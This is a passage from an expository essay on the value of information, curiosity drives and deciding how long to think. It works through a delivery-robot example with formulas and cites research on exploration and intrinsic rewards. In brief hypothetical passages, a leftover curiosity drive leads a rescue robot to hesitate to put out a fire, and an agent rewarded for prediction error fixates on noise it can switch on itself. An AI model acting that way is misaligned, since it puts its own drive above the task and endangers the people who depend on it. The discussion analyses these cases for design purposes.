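| One trial of the lift, starting from a belief of 0.4 | 0.28 bits | 0.054 |
| One trial of the lift, starting from a belief of 0.2 | 0.18 bits | 0 |
| Reading the sign by the ramp | 0.08 bits | 0.0054 |

The number of bits also stays the same when the stakes change. If the robot expects a thousand deliveries instead of twenty, a trial of the lift is worth fifty times as much but still gives 0.28 bits. But an activity that gives no information about anything the robot's decisions depend on is worth nothing, because it can't change those decisions.

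People and animals often want information that has no practical use. Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) describe this preference as reliable and argue that theories which define the value of information by the reward it brings can't explain it. *Merits of Curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, describes an experiment in which adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick. This is evidence about how evolution shaped human learners, but it doesn't settle whether an engineer should build a robot the same way.

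### Predicted information gain

Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, worked out how an agent should explore when its only aim is an accurate world model. Their agent moves among a finite number of states. It can see which state it is in, but it has to learn the probability that each action will lead to each possible next state. Write P for the true probabilities and P̂ for the agent's estimates. For a state *s* and an action *a*, the gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

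D(P ‖ P̂) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′ | s, a) log<sub>2</sub> [ P(s′ | s, a) / P̂(s′ | s, a) ],

which is zero when the estimates are exact and grows as they get worse. Adding the gaps for every pair of state and action gives what Little and Sommer call the agent's missing information.

The agent would like to pick the action that removes the most missing information, but the amount depends on the true probabilities, which it doesn't know. Little and Sommer prove that it can calculate the expected amount from its own beliefs. They call the result predicted information gain:

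PIG(a, s) = Σ<sub>s\*</sub> P̂(s\* | s, a) D(P̂<sup>new</sup> ‖ P̂).

Here *s*\* is a state that the action might lead to, and P̂<sup>new</sup> is the estimate the agent would have after seeing the action lead there. The agent imagines each outcome, works out how far it would shift its estimates, and averages the shifts. This measures the expected improvement in the agent's predictions, which is related to the drop in entropy in the card example but isn't always equal to it.

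Suppose a robot has never pressed a certain lift button and considers every success rate equally likely. It estimates the rate at one half, and one press will move that estimate to two thirds or one third, so the predicted information gain is 0.08 bits. After five successes and five failures the estimate is one half again, but another press would move it by only about 0.04, so the predicted gain is about 0.004 bits. The gain has fallen because the robot has less left to learn about the button, even though the button is no more predictable than before.

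Like the lift calculation, this one doesn't need a separate self-model. For a single action, it needs even less than expected value of information does, because the agent has to predict what it would believe afterwards but not what it would then choose.

Little and Sommer tested the idea on 200 examples of each of three kinds of small world:

- **Dense Worlds** have ten states and four actions, with random probabilities of moving between states.
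- **Mazes** have 36 rooms and four noisy directions of movement. Thirty portals in the walls all lead to the same room.
- **1-2-3 Worlds** have ten states and three actions. One action always leads to the same state, another leads to either of two states, and the last leads to any of three.

The lower benchmark was an agent that acts at random, and the upper benchmark was an agent that can jump to any state. In the Dense Worlds, the random agent came close to the upper benchmark. An agent that always took the action with the highest immediate predicted gain beat the random agent only in the 1-2-3 Worlds. In a maze, what remains to be learned may be many rooms away, and a rule that looks only one step ahead doesn't direct the agent there.

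Little and Sommer therefore had the agent plan about ten steps ahead, counting later gains slightly less than earlier ones. Planning helped most in the mazes and somewhat in the 1-2-3 Worlds. The plan is approximate, because it relies on the agent's imperfect map and treats each gain as fixed, although gains shrink as the agent learns. Even so, in the mazes and 1-2-3 Worlds the planning agent learned faster than agents using three older methods. The first method, choosing the least-tried action, did no better than acting at random in any world. The second, heading for rarely visited states, helped only in mazes. The third, learning to favour actions that had changed the agent's model, generally did worse than acting at random.

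Finally, Little and Sommer tested whether this learning was useful. They interrupted the agents at various points and had each one plan a route to a target, or plan how to gather as much reward as possible in 100 steps. Planned information gain was the only method always among the best, apart from the benchmark agents with impossible advantages. It also beat a reinforcement learner that had explored by setting itself targets to reach, even on navigation.

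This suggests that a robot can prepare for tasks nobody has given it yet by seeking information in general. But the test's design favours that conclusion, because the targets and rewards were spread over all the states, and no part of the world was as irrelevant as the card. The worlds were also tiny, and the agents' initial beliefs matched the way Little and Sommer had generated the worlds. In a real office building, most of what a robot could learn will never affect a delivery. Little and Sommer suggest bringing the two approaches closer together by weighting some information more heavily.

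### Adding information to preferences

A designer who wants the robot to care about both deliveries and knowledge can add the two together. Active inference, a framework that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, does this with a quantity called expected free energy, which the agent tries to make as small as possible. In the version that Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, derives, the expected free energy of a policy π at one time step is approximately

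G(π) = −E[ log P(o) ] − E[ D( Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ) ].

A policy here is a sequence of actions, *o* is what the agent will observe, *s* is the hidden state of the world, Q stands for the agent's beliefs, and E[ ] is again an average. P(o) is a probability distribution that gives higher probabilities to outcomes the agent prefers, so log P(o) can serve as utility. The second term is the information gain about the hidden state. Minimising G therefore means maximising expected utility plus information gain, and Kiefer notes that an agent without preferences would maximise only information gain.

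Since both terms are logarithms, adding them determines how much utility the robot will give up for information. If a designer gives an on-time delivery twice the probability of a late one, the difference in utility in base 2 is log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1. The robot would then be willing to make one delivery late to turn over the card, as long as its model includes the card's colour. If on-time deliveries had 1,024 times the probability of late ones, it would take ten cards to justify a late delivery. The designer therefore has to consider the robot's curiosity when choosing this ratio, even if the ratio seems to concern only deliveries.

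*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* uses a simulation to show what the information term does. A rat in a T-shaped maze can choose an arm with a small, certain reward or a risky arm that sometimes has a large one, but it doesn't know how often. An agent that values information about this probability tries the risky arm early and then settles on whichever arm looks better. Without the term, an agent that consistently takes its best-scoring option is very unlikely to find out that the risky arm is better, even when that arm has the large reward three times in four.

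In another version, the odds change at random from trial to trial, but the rat can look at a cue that reveals them. An agent that seeks information about the current state looks at the cue and gets more reward than an agent that explores at random.

The cue can be worth looking at without any bonus for information. Suppose the safe arm always gives one food pellet, and the risky arm gives four with probability 0.85 on half the trials and 0.15 on the rest. A rat that ignores the cue should always take the risky arm, for an average of 2 pellets. If it uses the cue, it can switch to the safe arm on bad trials and average 0.5 × 3.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.2. Active inference needs the information term here because it scores each policy as a whole sequence of actions, so "look at the cue, then take the risky arm" gets no credit for the possibility that the rat will switch arms after looking. Expected value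 of information includes that possibility because it takes the maximum over actions after each outcome of looking.

The paper acknowledges several problems with a plain sum. The agent's preferences don't direct its search for information, so it is no more interested in facts about large rewards than in facts about small ones. In an experiment by Blanchard and colleagues, monkeys chose between gambles for water, one of which gave an early signal of the result. They preferred the signal more strongly when more water was at stake, whereas the sum predicts the same preference at every stake. *Computational mechanisms* can reproduce the monkeys' behaviour by assuming that choices become less random as the rewards grow. Expected value of information fits the monkeys no better, because it predicts that they would be indifferent to a signal they couldn't use.

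The sum also doesn't make information worth more when the agent has longer to use it. People explore more when they have more choices ahead, and so should the robot in the lift example. The paper suggests that a discounting parameter for information might fix this. But it would only approximate the value that planning over belief states already calculates from the number of deliveries left.

Peterson and Verstynen (2021) argue in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma* that exploration should aim at learning for its own sake. They model behaviour as a competition between two separate strategies, one that seeks reward and one that seeks information. The designer therefore doesn't have to set an exchange rate between bits and deliveries, but the robot might still spend the hour on the card whenever the information-seeking strategy is in control.

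### Which measure suits which purpose

A designer who doesn't know what the robot will need to know could use one of several measures as a proxy for usefulness. Gruaz and colleagues compared six of them in simulated worlds of 100 states, made of corridors and rooms. Some rooms were easy to fall into and hard to leave, some had exits to many distant places, and in others actions had partly random results. Each agent learned a world model as it went and used it to plan.

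The agents had three goals, which were to find every state, build an accurate model, and visit all the states equally often. Across 135 classes of environment, information gain worked best overall for finding states and building models, while novelty, which rewards visits to rarely seen states, worked best for visiting states equally often. An agent that combined the two came close to the best score on every goal. Agents that sought surprising transitions did well at first but later lingered in the random rooms, where transitions stay surprising.

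Gruaz and colleagues then hid a reward in these worlds. Information gain was the best measure when the reward was there from the start, or when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned where it was. When the reward appeared late and the agent wasn't notified, novelty did best. An agent that seeks information gain loses interest in a place once it can predict what its actions will do there. A novelty-seeking agent keeps returning to places it hasn't seen for a while, so it is more likely to find the new reward.

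The ranking also depended heavily on the layout. Novelty was among the best measures for finding states when most of them lay along a single line, but among the worst when the same number formed a branching tree. A novelty-seeking agent can follow one branch without trying the others it passes. So information gain and novelty can substitute for usefulness only under certain assumptions about the environment. A designer who knows enough to choose well between them may also be able to estimate some of the usefulness directly.

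### Behaving curiously without being curious

In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares distinguishes three things that people often conflate when they discuss AI and curiosity: investigating surprises as a curious person would, having a drive that produces this behaviour, and valuing curiosity as an end in itself. He argues that learning sometimes requires the behaviour, but that the behaviour doesn't require a human-like drive or a love of curiosity. He compares this with survival. A robot that has to fetch coffee must avoid being hit by a truck, but it doesn't need to fear death to do so. It can reject a route through traffic because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were destroyed.

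The later online supplement, *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, considers an objection about information whose use nobody can foresee. Someone notices an odd patch of dirt, digs there out of curiosity, and finds treasure. A calculation that begins with a list of future decisions would seem to miss the treasure, because "where to dig" wasn't on the list. The essay's answer is that an agent could treat such discoveries as a category. It could learn which kinds of oddity have led to useful discoveries in the past, then investigate some of them whenever they turn up and others only when that takes little effort.

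The delivery robot could do this by keeping simple records. If one in fifty of its inspections of oddities later saved ten deliveries, inspecting a similar oddity is worth about 0.2 deliveries, before accounting for the time and effort of inspecting it. The robot needs enough experience to estimate this rate, but it doesn't need to know how the information will help. Its estimate will be poor for a kind of oddity it has never seen.

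The essay also argues that an agent that already calculates the value of information would have no reason to make itself enjoy discovery. It compares this to taking a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. The pill wouldn't improve a person's shopping trips, and it might leave them opening and closing doors without going anywhere. An AI that started out with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation to save resources for its other goals. The essay considers this the most likely outcome for a superintelligence but doesn't claim it is certain. It allows that large language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

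Some replies to Soares concern how an agent becomes able to do the calculation. At the start of training, a reinforcement learner may have no world model good enough to plan with. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards are so far apart that a learner that acts at random rarely finds one, so researchers have added curiosity rewards for it to learn from in the meantime. On this view, a drive is useful, and perhaps essential, until the agent can recognise for itself that it ought to explore. A designer might then be able to switch the drive off, since a capable agent will read a boring manual if it needs the information in it.

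This reply is compatible with Soares's distinction. On this view, a drive may be a practical way to produce the behaviour early on, and the rat that never discovers the better arm shows why a weak planner might need one. The risk is that a drive that helps in training could remain afterwards and compete with the system's other goals. For example, a rescue robot with a strong enough interest in how people behave in fires might hesitate to put one out.

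Another reply is that an AI may not need individual curiosity if many copies of it share what they learn. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, but an engineer can copy a trained network into every new robot. The copies can also divide up the exploring. Suppose a hundred delivery robots work in the same building, and each assigns a probability of 0.4 to the lift giving priority. The operator could have forty of them act as if it does and the other sixty act as if it doesn't, and then pool the results. This is posterior sampling spread over a fleet. Each robot acts on its assigned belief without trying to test it, but the fleet soon learns whether the lift gives priority.

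Copies are less helpful when the useful facts differ from place to place. Data from a thousand robots in other buildings can show how often lifts give priority, but not whether this robot's own lift does. The operator still has to decide how to divide up the exploring, so part of the drive to learn has moved from the robots to the system that manages them.

### Whether the useful version is a drive

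Expected value of information may seem an odd thing to call a drive, because it falls to zero when there is no decision left to improve. On the evening before the building closes for good, the robot has no more deliveries to plan, so every training activity has zero value for it. A robot that values information gain for its own sake would still turn over the card.

Information gain can run out too. In simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, agents that sought it acted almost at random once they knew their worlds well. Hunger also disappears after a meal, and people still call it a drive, so a motive can sometimes fall to zero and still count as one.

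The difference is clearer when learning conflicts with the agent's other goals. A robot that values information for its own sake will sometimes accept fewer deliveries to learn something. A robot that maximises expected value of information may delay a delivery to test the lift, but only if it expects the test to bring more deliveries overall, because it gives no weight to learning itself. If "drive" means a motive that can compete with an agent's other goals, the second robot doesn't have a drive to learn.

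If "drive" means a disposition to seek out learning and put effort into it, the robot has one. It would ride the lift when the ramp looks better, read the file before anyone asks it to, and keep checking oddities that have been worth checking before. A robot with a long future and varied work nearly always faces some decision that learning could improve, so it would rarely lack this disposition. A designer who wants the robot to keep learning when nobody has a use for the knowledge must make information one of its goals, and the robot will then deliver some parcels late in order to learn.

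## What the calculation assumes about the agent's later reasoning

One trial of the lift is worth 0.054 per delivery to a robot that will take the lift after a success and the ramp after a failure. If the robot might respond differently, the trial is worth less, and its value can be negative. Good's theorem excludes negative values only because it assumes that the agent is certain how it will reason once it has the information.

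### Where the assumptions enter the proof

The proof compares Σ<sub>o</sub> max<sub>a</sub> g(a, o), the expected utility of learning first, with max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>o</sub> g(a, o), the expected utility of deciding now. The agent can calculate the second quantity from its present beliefs and goals alone. To calculate the first, it must also predict what it will do later, which requires assumptions about its later reasoning.

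The "max" inside the sum assigns each outcome the value of the best action the agent could take after it. The calculation therefore assumes the agent is certain that it will find that action and take it.

The proof also assumes, less obviously, that the agent will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, which philosophers call conditionalisation. The agent calculates g(a, o) from the probabilities it has now, but it will make its later choice with whatever probabilities it has then. If those are not p(θ | o), the action that looks best to it may not be the one with the largest g.

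Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* lists both assumptions and adds that the agent's preferences must stay the same. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* points out that the updating assumption concerns what the agent expects to do, which can differ from what it does. The proof doesn't apply to an agent that always conditionalises but is unsure that it will. An agent that is certain it will conditionalise satisfies the assumption even if it then fails to do so.

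### A robot that may misjudge a failed trial

Suppose the robot sometimes takes the lift even after a failed trial, perhaps because its software records some failures as successes. Let ε be the probability that it makes this error after a failure, and suppose that it always responds correctly to a success. A failed trial contributes 0.276 to the robot's expected utility if it then uses the ramp, but only 0.162 if it uses the lift. The value of the trial per later delivery is therefore

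0.054 − 0.114ε.

An error rate of 20% reduces the value to about 0.031. Above about 47%, the value is negative, and the robot should turn down the trial even if running it takes no resources.

If the robot makes the opposite error and sticks with the ramp after some successful trials, it loses part of the benefit but does no worse than a robot that never ran the trial. Information is harmful only when it may lead the agent to do something worse than it would have done without it.

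Errors in belief matter only if they change the choice. After a failed trial, the robot should assign a probability of 0.09 to priority, and it takes the lift only if that probability is above 0.5. A robot that updates carelessly and arrives at 0.3 still picks the ramp, so the original value of 0.054 is correct for it.

To allow for any pattern of errors, a designer can replace the first "max" with the probability of each choice:

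Value = Σ<sub>o</sub> Σ<sub>a</sub> p(choose a | o) g(a, o) − max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>o</sub> g(a, o).

This is Neth's general value of information in the notation used here. It also covers a robot that picks its later route by posterior sampling. Such a robot would take the lift two times in three after a success and about one time in eleven after a failure. With the trial, it would therefore do about 0.026 better per delivery than if it always used the ramp.

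The formula assumes that, once the outcome is known, the agent's errors are unrelated to which action is really best. Neth proves that, under this assumption, doubts about updating never make information more valuable. Without the assumption, such doubts could make it more valuable. For example, the robot's errors would help it if it happened to disregard failed trials mainly when the lift did give it priority.

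### Neth's case for refusing free information

Neth concludes that a rational agent may have to refuse free information. In his main example, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can decline to bet, or she can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. She can also look at the first toss before deciding.

Ann would decline the bet if she decided now, and she would still decline if she looked at the first toss and conditionalised on it, because the tosses are independent. But she thinks there is a probability ε that, after looking, she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then take the bet, which by her present beliefs has an expected value of −$0.50. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars, so she does better not to look.

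Ann learns nothing useful from the first toss, so Neth adds a case in which she does. The coin has an unknown bias, and one head raises the probability of another to two thirds. Ann can decline to bet, place a bet that wins or loses $1, or place one that wins $2 or loses $10. After a head, the small bet on heads is worth $0.33 and the large one −$2. If ε is the probability that she becomes overconfident and takes the large bet, seeing the first toss is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars, which is negative once ε exceeds one seventh. Neth puts her overconfident belief at 0.9, but the two bets tie at $0.80 there, so the example needs a slightly higher figure, such as 0.95.

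Neth argues that even if a rational person would conditionalise, Ann can rationally doubt that she will, because a rule about how to update doesn't require anyone to be certain of following it. A runner can plan to finish a race while giving some probability to dropping out. A stroke or a drug could disrupt Ann's reasoning, and if all her friends commit the gambler's fallacy, she has evidence that she might too. If she gave such a failure zero probability, conditionalising on new evidence could never raise it. Neth notes that AI agents can malfunction as well. The argument is, if anything, easier to accept for a robot, because an engineer with a log of its faults would have no reason to program it to assume that it has none.

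Wheeler quotes a different argument from Leonard Savage, that information can't hurt because a person is free to ignore an observation. But once Ann has committed the fallacy, she won't want to ignore what she saw, because the bet will look good to her. To be safe, she would have to bind herself in advance, and Neth compares her to Odysseus.

This may be easier for a machine than for Ann. Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with Conditionality, the principle that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. The agent can then choose any way of matching actions to answers, including the same action for every answer, so its best option can't be worse than the best fixed action. It can do this without learning the answer, for example by programming a computer to place one bet if the answer is yes and another if it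 is no.

The delivery robot could write such a rule before the trial ("lift after a success, ramp after a failure") and let the dispatch software apply it. If the software records the outcome correctly, the trial is worth 0.054 again, however badly the robot would have reasoned the next morning. The robot then does not need to predict its own reasoning. Writing the rule in advance works for two outcomes, but it is much harder for a file of room changes that could contain almost anything.

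Neth proves that for any positive chance of error, however small, free information has negative value in some decision, provided that errors are unrelated to what is best and that outcomes can have any utility in a range. To construct such a decision, he takes a fact to which the agent should give probability *r* but might give a higher probability *q*. He then offers a bet that breaks even at a probability between the two, so that it looks good to an agent who gives the fact probability *q* even though it is bad at *r*.

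The theorem doesn't show that such decisions are common. In the lift example, suppose the robot's errors had the worst possible effect, making every parcel late whenever it misjudged the trial, whether the trial had succeeded or failed. The chance of error would still have to exceed about 8% (0.054 ÷ 0.654) before the trial became harmful. For a robot that rarely makes mistakes, the main risk is in decisions where learning brings a modest benefit but misunderstanding causes a very large loss.

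The result also affects some proposals in AI safety. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an AI that always defers to humans, and Neth observes that their model relies on information never having negative value. In *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, Neth (2023) argues that existing ideas for designing beneficial AI assume an implausibly strong conception of rationality.

### Exceptions for agents that reason correctly

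Other exceptions to Good's theorem don't involve any expected error. The simplest arise when gathering information changes the situation. If the robot's trial run holds up the staff and the manager responds by removing the robot's priority, the loss may outweigh the value of what the robot learns. This is an ordinary effect of an action, and a good world model would predict it.

In other cases the agent values its own ignorance. Schwarz describes someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. A plot summary would spoil the novel and leave the reader with the biography, so the reader rationally avoids the summary. Someone who reads it learns who the villain is, but Schwarz attributes the loss of suspense to their knowing that they know this. A robot that values only punctual parcels doesn't have this problem.

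Information can also harm an agent because of how others respond to its being informed. Wheeler gives an example by Martin Osborne in which two players don't know which of two states they are in. The second player has a safe option and two risky ones, each excellent in one state and worthless in the other. When both players are ignorant, the second plays safe, the first cooperates, and each gets 2. If the second player learns the state, it will always pick the risky option that suits that state. The first player foresees this and protects itself, and the second gets at most 1.5. The harm depends on the first player knowing that the second is informed. If the second player learned the state secretly, it would get 3.

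In a related case from Schwarz, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would pick without any evidence and puts $1 in it. You can read a note about which box has the money, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you don't read it, you can expect $1, but if you do, you will follow it, and your expected gain is $0.90.

Ahmed and Salow's clock example involves a limit on what the agent knows about its own evidence. The clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a glance narrows the position down to three neighbouring ones. For 60 cents each, you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd and a bet that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, you should buy neither. If you look, you buy the losing bet wherever the hand is. When it is at 53, for example, you are left with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so you bet on even.

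If you knew that your glance had left exactly those three possibilities, you could avoid this by inferring that the position was 53, the only one that leaves them. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether someone can have evidence without knowing what it is. A robot that stores its sensor's output and knows how the sensor works can identify the middle position.

The remaining exceptions depend on the agent's rule for choosing. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But if someone adds an 89% chance of $1 million to both options, many of the same people switch to the second, which now pays $1 million for certain. Economists call this pattern the Allais paradox, and it violates expected utility theory. Ahmed and Salow show that, in at least one of these choices, such people would rather not find out beforehand whether the draw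 falls in the 89%. If they learned that it didn't, the two choices would become identical, so in at least one of them they would be willing to take the option they now reject.

Agents with imprecise probabilities can face the same problem even when nobody else is involved. Suppose a bet wins $3 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $2 otherwise, so its expected value is $0.50. Before deciding, the agent can learn for free whether the coin matched a second coin of completely unknown bias. After either answer, the probability that the fair coin landed heads could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that judges bets by their worst case would then refuse the bet, giving up an expected $0.50. Neth quotes Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who knew of only one theory under which an agent never pays to avoid free evidence: Bayesian decision theory with a single, well-behaved set of starting probabilities.

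Most of these exceptions involve a fact about the agent, but a designer could represent each of those facts in a part of the system that is already there:

| Cause of the exception | Relevant fact about the agent | Where a design can represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking changes the world | None beyond the effects of its actions | World model |
| The agent values ignorance | What it knows | Utility function |
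| Others respond to what it knows | What others believe it knows | World model, which includes the other agents |
| Somebody has predicted its choice | What it would choose without the information | World model |
| It can't tell what it observed | What its evidence was | Belief state |
| It follows another decision theory | What it will choose after learning | Probability of each later choice |

### Deciding whether to think longer

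The robot could also spend its free hour planning a better order for tomorrow's deliveries. Planning would give it no new information, and an ideal Bayesian agent would gain nothing from it, because its beliefs would already reflect everything that follows from its evidence. Real agents do gain from thinking. A chess player who knows the rules and can see the board has all the information needed to work out the best move, but may still need an hour to find it.

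According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed in 1968 that thought could be valued in the same way as information. Good suggested using the idea to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed it into a theory of how a program should choose its own computations. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus a penalty for the time it takes. *Learning to Select Computations* (Callaway and colleagues, 2017) gives the full definition, which also counts the benefits and penalties of any further computations the agent would go on to do.

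The mathematics closely resembles planning over belief states. Write *b* for the agent's current beliefs, *r* for a possible result of a computation, b<sub>r</sub> for the beliefs it would have after that result, and *c* for the cost. With one kind of computation available,

V(b) = max { max<sub>a</sub> E[u(a) | b], −c + Σ<sub>r</sub> p(r | b) V(b<sub>r</sub>) }.

The left-hand option is to stop thinking and act, and the right-hand option is to think more. To use the equation, the agent needs p(r | b), the probability that its thinking will produce each result. It can't get this probability by running the computation, because it would then already have spent the computing time.

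Suppose the robot has logged the results of fifty evenings on which its planner ran for an hour. The planner found a saving of three deliveries on ten of those evenings and nothing on the others, so an hour of planning is worth about 0.6 deliveries. Testing the lift is worth 1.08, so the robot should do that instead. It can make this comparison without knowing how the planner works.

An agent that rides an unreliable lift may deliver a parcel late, but simulating the ride while thinking takes the same computing time whether or not the lift is reliable. Hay and colleagues therefore criticise programs that choose simulations with methods designed for real trials. Those methods avoid actions that currently look poor, even when simulating them would be informative, and they have no rule for when to stop simulating.

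To decide whether to stop or think for another minute, the robot has to estimate what that minute would produce. That estimate also takes time, so it may first need to estimate whether the estimate is worth making, and so on. If every decision to think requires an earlier decision, the robot never delivers anything.

An agent can avoid the regress if it makes the estimate with a rule that it applies without first deliberating about whether to use it. The rule needn't be perfect. The designer can run the robot with and without it and keep whichever version delivers more parcels on time, after counting the time the rule takes. This is the approach behind Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality.

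For some problems, the designer can work out the best rule in advance. Suppose the robot must choose between the ramp, with its known success rate of 0.6, and a new route for which it considers every success rate equally likely. Each simulated trip along the new route reduces the robot's payoff by 0.01 of a delivery. A result by Hay and colleagues implies that the best policy for one delivery never runs more than 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.01 − 3 = 21 simulations. This problem is small enough that the designer can solve it by computer and give the robot a table showing when to stop simulating.

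In larger problems the program needs an approximation. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes a program for the board game Othello that chose search steps by their estimated value. It valued each step as if it would be the last, though the paper showed that this assumption is untenable in general. The program still soundly beat a standard search method that evaluated positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions. Hay and colleagues prove that this one-step rule never keeps computing when the best policy would stop, but it may stop too early, as one-step valuation of lift trials did.

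Agents can also learn the estimate. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz et al., 1989) defines the value of a computation by the beliefs it is likely to produce. It proposes that a system learn about its own problem-solving from experience and analyse past attempts when it isn't under time pressure. The method works even when the description of how the system performs is incomplete. Callaway and colleagues' program learns a rule for selecting computations, using the fact that a computation's true value lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information. For a robot that gives the lift's priority a probability of 0.2, those limits are 0 and 0.06 per delivery, so a learned estimate between them could avoid the mistake of never investigating.

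Such a rule has to consider the whole decision, because the value of thinking about one option depends on the others. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the agent should examine a risky option if it has a poor fallback, but a safer option if its fallback is somewhat better. The belief state already includes all the options, so it can provide the information the rule needs.

In *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) proposes combining these choices in a single drive. The agent would be rewarded for learning progress and penalized for the observation, action, computation and memory it uses. Csaky predicts that an agent that adjusts its use of these resources as it goes will do better than one with a fixed schedule and the same resource budget, but accepts that the resources needed to make the adjustments might cancel the gain. The paper is a research plan, so this prediction still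 needs testing.

### A probability of error or a separate component

For the robot that may misjudge a failed trial, the calculation needs one extra number, ε. A designer can store ε in the world model next to the lift's success rates and treat it the same way. The robot can estimate ε from its log by counting how often it took the lift after a failed trial. It doesn't have to recognise those choices as mistakes, because the formula uses only the probability of each choice.

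The value of ε has to come from outside the robot's usual way of looking ahead. A robot that imagines its future by running its own updating and decision rules will always predict that it follows them correctly, so it will always set ε to zero. An unreliable agent needs a record of how it actually behaves to estimate ε, or its designer has to supply the value. The agent therefore has to represent a fact about itself explicitly, though it can do so without a separate component.

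If the robot misreads trials mostly when the lift is crowded, it may need one probability of error for crowded lifts and another for empty ones. Similarly, an hour of planning may help much more before a busy day than before a quiet one, so the robot may need a separate estimate for each. If many such conditions matter, an engineer may prefer to train a network to predict the robot's errors or the results of its planning. That network would be a separate self-model, but the engineer would have added it because the probabilities are hard to estimate. The formula would work just as well if they came from the world model. A technician might also replace the robot's software, which could make its later choices differ from the ones it would endorse now. The probability of each choice can include that possibility too, if the robot can estimate it.

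## Estimating where a neural network's predictions are wrong

The robot could calculate the information gain from a trial of the lift because it represented its beliefs about the lift as a single probability, 0.4. An ordinary neural network doesn't supply that probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its predictions fit the data, leaving a single setting of those parameters. Bayes' rule needs probabilities over rival explanations, but the network stores only one explanation. It may predict a 0.54 chance that a delivery by lift will be on time, but it could give the same figure either because the lift is erratic or because it has had too few rides to learn from.

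A designer who uses a network as the world model therefore has to estimate information gain indirectly. The program can measure the network's error after each event, compare the predictions of several networks, or train a second network to predict the first one's errors.

### Prediction error after the event

To use prediction error as a reward, the program has the world model predict what will follow an action, lets the agent act, and measures the distance between the prediction and the observation. It gives the agent that distance as a reward, then trains the world model on the new observation. Reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever led to large errors. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces this reward to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Later versions measure the distance between learned summaries of images instead of raw pixels.

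The reward fades, as it should, when the outcome is predictable, but it doesn't fade when the outcome is random. If the world model outputs probabilities, a natural measure of its error is −log<sub>2</sub> p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the robot can toss a fair coin or press a light switch that always works, and at first it considers all rates of heads equally likely, and likewise all success rates for the switch. The table gives the figures for the next attempt, assuming half the tosses so far have landed heads.

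| Attempts so far | Prediction error, coin | Information gain about the coin's bias | Prediction error, switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.058 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.007 bits | 0.014 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.0007 bits | 0.0014 bits |

After a thousand tosses the robot has collected about 1,000 bits of prediction error, while its uncertainty about the coin's bias has fallen by only about 4 bits. It can predict the coin as well as anyone could, but each toss still gives it a reward of 1 bit. A robot with this reward would soon stop trying the switch but might never stop tossing the coin. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because a screen full of static would also hold such an agent's attention.

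Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured how much this matters in a simulation of a car driving in a valley. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited. An agent with a prediction-error reward visited 91% of them. When they added an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers, the same kind of agent visited only 13%. Its reward measured error in learned features that were meant to leave out whatever the agent can't control. The features didn't prevent this drop, perhaps because the agent could switch on the noise itself.

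Prediction error can still work well as a reward where there is more to learn than noise. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* compared 24 intrinsic rewards, all using DreamerV3, a learning system that trains a world model and then practises inside the model's predictions. In Craftax, a game of gathering resources and crafting tools, plain prediction error was among the strongest rewards, ahead of many more elaborate ones. Each agent explored for five million steps without any task, and the best then reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the game's own rewards.

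This method stores nothing about the learner except the world model. The program computes each error, gives it to the agent as a reward and can then discard it. But the program can't compute the error of an action the agent hasn't taken, so the agent has to generalise from past errors. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the part of the agent that chooses actions does this by gradually developing a tendency to go where errors have been large.

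### Disagreement among several world models

A designer can train ten world models instead of one, each starting from different random parameters. The models may all fit the rides the robot has taken and still make different predictions about rides it hasn't. Where they have had plenty of data, their predictions should converge, so their disagreement gives a rough measure of how much is left to learn. The agent can calculate this measure before acting.

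The lift shows why this can work. Suppose four of the ten models give a delivery by lift a 0.9 chance of being on time and the other six give it 0.3. Write p<sub>k</sub> for the prediction of model *k*, K for the number of models and H for entropy. The estimated information gain is

H( (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> ) − (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> H(p<sub>k</sub>).

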